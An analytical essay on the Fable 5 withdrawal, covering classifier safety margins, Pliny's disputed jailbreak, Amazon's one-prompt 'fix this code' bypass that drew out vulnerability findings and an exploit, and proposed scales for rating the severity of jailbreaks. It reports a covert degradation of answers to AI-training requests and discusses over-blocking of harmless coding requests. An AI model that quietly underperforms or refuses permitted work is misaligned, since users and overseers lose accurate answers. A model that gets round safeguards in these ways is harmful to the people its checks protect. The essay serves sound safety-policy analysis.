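If h is 99 times b (an invented figure), the service should block any request with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, although nearly all requests close to that limit are innocent. A more capable model raises h, which is a reason to widen the margin, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic also kept b down by passing blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so that users still got an answer.

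Users noticed the difference at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. At first, Anthropic also deliberately gave worse answers, without saying so, to people who wanted help training advanced language models. Critics objected that this would interfere with benchmarking and public-interest research, and the day after the launch Anthropic agreed to openly route those requests to Opus 4.8. Security testers need the same openness so that they know which model wrote a weak answer.

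Outsiders cannot easily measure how wide the margin is. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tried to do so by asking Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, with Opus 4.8 as a control. Its main caveat is that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same, so any measured rate holds only for the day of the test. One such change came in August, when Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* announced an update that would block many fewer harmless biology questions.

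Anthropic also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, reviewed patterns of use afterwards, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's teams in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company had warned at the launch that people would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks already worked against every safeguard in the industry. It claimed only that a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers would either achieve little or take considerable resources to find, and that monitoring would quickly catch anyone who succeeded.

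### A disputed claim and a report from Amazon

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions by using several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the classifiers are separate from the model and were still working.

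Outsiders had no good way to tell which account was right. A screenshot can't prove which model wrote an answer, especially on a service that passes sensitive requests to another model, and only Anthropic could check its records. The two sides also defined success differently. Pliny's claim rested on getting the model to answer questions about restricted subjects, while Anthropic counted a jailbreak only if it defeated the core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something as serious as a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

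Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, raised the concern that led to the withdrawal. Its researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who spoke to senior officials that week. Amazon did not confirm this or discuss the details. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, so it isn't clear who started the inquiry.

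The method seems to have been simple. Anthropic described it as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", although Politico wrote of a series of prompts. If that one prompt was enough, the researchers had found a weakness in Anthropic's risk categories. Fixing simple flaws is classed as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and finding flaws that only Fable 5 can find as high-risk. The same prompt could lead to any of the three, depending on what is wrong with the code, and an input classifier must decide before the model has looked for flaws.

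### The order and the return

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an order that placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, the rules that normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the service, so it switched both models off for everyone.

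The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the order. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Reuters that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or take the model down. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand of a national security threat. These accounts are compatible if a day of talks ended with a short deadline. According to Financial Express, Amodei argued in those talks that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a universal jailbreak.

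The public had very little evidence to judge the order by. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a bypass. Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, and early news coverage, such as Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), relied on Anthropic's statement.

Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of having already used Amazon's method, but it could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company, and pointed out that it blocks access from inside China. The block is weak reassurance, because Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to get around it. Foreign access would at least explain why the order, on paper, left every American free to use the bypass. But Jimmy Goodrich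 of the University of California told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

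### How strong Anthropic's defence was

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company gave the same code to less capable models, and several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. Five of the eight were Anthropic's own, but one was Kimi K2.7, an open model. Techzine concluded from this that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

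These tests are good evidence that Amazon's particular findings were of little use to an attacker, but they don't show what else the same request could have produced. A model can find only simple flaws in a program that has no others, and on 12 June Anthropic described the flaws it had seen as minor and previously known. A more informative test would give Fable 5 the same request with code that contains a flaw no weaker model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, but the results it published all concern the flaws in Amazon's report.

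The company's account also became less favourable over time. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and it first mentioned code for exploiting one of them on 30 June. Anthropic describes everything in the report as routine defensive work of a kind that Fable 5 blocks only out of caution. That is a fair description of finding simple flaws, but the list of categories that Anthropic published in July puts writing exploits under high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block for everyone. The exploit was minor because any of the other models could have written it, but the classifier should still have blocked it under Anthropic's own rules.

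Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answer may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure does not cover adapted versions of the technique.

The new classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's tests, found the same flaws. Someone who repeated Amazon's request might therefore get much the same help as before. Any benefit comes from keeping such requests from a model that could find much more difficult flaws.

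Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more of the harmless requests that programmers make during routine coding and debugging. Nearly everyone who asks a model to fix code just wants working code. The company published the share of bypass attempts that the classifier catches but not the share of ordinary requests that it blocks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies the extra blocking.

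According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the export controls. If CAISI did think so highly of the original safeguards, the order is harder to explain by their quality alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's static attacks in July also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did get OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but no comparable order followed.

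### Why nobody could agree whether it was a jailbreak

In its account of 30 June, Anthropic distinguished three results of bypassing a classifier. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer that the service would have blocked only because of the safety margin, or sometimes one whose purpose is ambiguous. A student might get help finding a textbook error in a web form. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous output, such as a working exploit for a certain type of flaw, but fails at the next stage of an attack. With a universal jailbreak, the same attacker could find the flaw, write the exploit, and hide the intrusion.

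Amazon's method was a jailbreak if the word covers any way of getting an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but not under the stricter definition that Anthropic had used against Pliny, which requires serious help with something dangerous. The officials and the company could therefore have agreed on every fact in Amazon's report and still disagreed about whether Fable 5 had been jailbroken. Techzine noticed that Anthropic had started to replace "jailbreak" with the milder "bypass".

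A wide safety margin makes the confusion worse. A company that blocks many harmless requests creates many ways to get a harmless answer past its filters, and someone can report each of them as a jailbreak. If another company lets its model find simple flaws for anyone who asks, nobody can report that as a jailbreak. Counting bypasses would therefore make the more cautious company look less secure. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, when it pointed out that other public models found the same flaws without a bypass.

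### Anthropic's severity scale

Researchers had already tried to score jailbreaks. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which comes from a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, the score out of ten is

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F),

where V is the share of AI companies whose products the jailbreak works on, M is the share of models, R is the share of forbidden subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and F is the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works on three companies out of five, seven models out of ten and two subjects out of three, with answers of 80 per cent quality, scores 6.95. The formula is useful for comparing techniques, but it has no term for whether the answers give an attacker anything new. A jailbreak that gets every model on the market to repeat a library book could score ten.

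In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which starts from what the attacker gains. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert has to sort through to find the parts that work scores lower.
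- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to carrying out an attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in computer security.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, gets 0.

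The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0, "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, "critical". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores fits this design because adding points on an exponential scale multiplies the risk. If each extra point tripled the risk, for example, a jailbreak with two extra points would be nine times as dangerous. If capability gain is 0, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

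Reviewers may raise the level given by the sum if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, one that exploits something so basic to the model that fixing it will take a long time, and one that becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

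### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that an enormous number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool can do. The capability gain is then very large. If the technique can find only that flaw, it scores 0 for breadth, but a reviewer could still raise the final level because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

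An attacker who uses a jailbreak to get a model to find Log4Shell today gains nothing, because every security scanner detects it. The capability gain is 0, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The same output would have helped an attacker more before scanners could detect the vulnerability.

This is a sensible way to rate a particular piece of information, but a riskier way to rate a method of obtaining information. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak has good reason to demonstrate it on an old flaw like Log4Shell, since finding an unknown one could endanger real systems. If the reviewers score only the demonstration, the researcher gets a zero, even if the same method would have found an equally serious unknown flaw. Old flaws are also a poor test of the model because its training data probably includes descriptions of them. To measure capability gain properly, the reviewers would have to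 try the jailbreak themselves on unpublished flaws.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's request produced a capability gain of 0, so it would be rated CJS-0. If it also worked on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find, it would score high on capability gain. It would also score high on breadth because it works on many programs, on ease because it takes no skill, and on discoverability because the press has printed it. Its rating would then be somewhere near the top of the scale. Using the scale in June would not have ended the argument, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test the request on code with such flaws.

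### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its framework for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar", though it found no confirmation that Anthropic, a Forum member, had helped write the new framework. The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3.

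| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do | Attacks about as capable as those of a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
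| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The two capability scores measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. Adding them gives a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for this rating, whereas in Anthropic's draft it overrides the other scores only when it is 0. The other scores can therefore contribute more to the rating of a well-known, easy jailbreak with a small capability gain under Anthropic's system. The Forum says companies should handle jailbreaks that score 0 through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings, and stresses that these jailbreaks may still be harmful.

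Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attacker who jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless the model can do it better.

The two ends of the capability-gain score seem to use different comparisons. A jailbreak gets 0 if the attacker could do as well with other tools, and 3 if it makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. These comparisons are consistent for the most advanced model on the market. But a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model could still give an attacker less than a freely downloadable model would, so it could qualify for both scores. A score of 0 would match the framework's purpose, but reviewers need a clear rule about which comparison takes priority.

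Both systems assess a jailbreak technique more than its consequences. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by what happened, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak alone. This distinction would have mattered in June if officials were right that a group linked to China was using Amazon's method. None of Anthropic's four axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak. A reviewer could use their judgement to raise the level for that reason, and Anthropic gives active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class.

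### Who does the scoring, and against what

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposals to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. It argues that when a security problem will never be completely solved, organisations need a common way to describe its severity so that they can decide what to fix first. Organisations can still score the same flaw differently under CVSS, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did with EchoLeak.

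In that case the company gave the higher score. An AI company has more reason to give a low score if a high one could lead to a government order. Anthropic's rule against lowering a score does little to prevent this, because the company already uses its discretion when it scores the axes. It chooses which other models to test and how hard to try with each, and it decides whether their answers are equivalent. If it finds one cheap model that does as well, capability gain falls to 0 and the rest of the evidence no longer matters. Researchers send jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic, which reviews them itself. An independent body like the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want could repeat the comparison, and CAISI's tests in June show that a government laboratory can get the necessary access.

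Outsiders who report a jailbreak may also have their own interests. Amazon and Microsoft compete with the companies whose models' jailbreaks they might report, and a competitor would benefit from a high score. This is another reason to publish the comparison behind a score along with the score, at least after the company has fixed the problem.

The moving baseline is harder to correct because it also makes the scales useful. A company would waste its staff's time if it treated a bypass as an emergency when attackers could do as well with an open model. But the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are only months behind, so a jailbreak rated critical in January could fall to CJS-0 by the summer without anyone having fixed it, even though attackers would have become more dangerous in the meantime.

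One careless company could in this way lower the scores of jailbreaks of other companies' models. If it released a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaking its rivals' models would give attackers less new capability, and the rivals would have less reason to fix those jailbreaks. The scoring can also become circular. Suppose two companies' models can both write a certain kind of exploit, but only after a jailbreak. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an available tool, both jailbreaks score 0, even though either one would greatly help an attacker who had neither. Reviewers can avoid this by counting only what a model does without a jailbreak, except for open models, whose safeguards users can remove.

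A score also has to lead to some action. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has not proposed a severity level at which a company should withdraw a model or a government should order it to do so. In June it argued against withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, because applying that standard generally would halt all new releases. That is probably true if the standard covers every narrow bypass. But Sacks had described a demand to fix this particular bypass, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had a classifier that blocked it.

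Anthropic wants a statutory process to govern such decisions and hopes the industry's framework will become a basis for regulation. Techzine sees this as an attempt to write the rules for the whole industry. The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 of the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.
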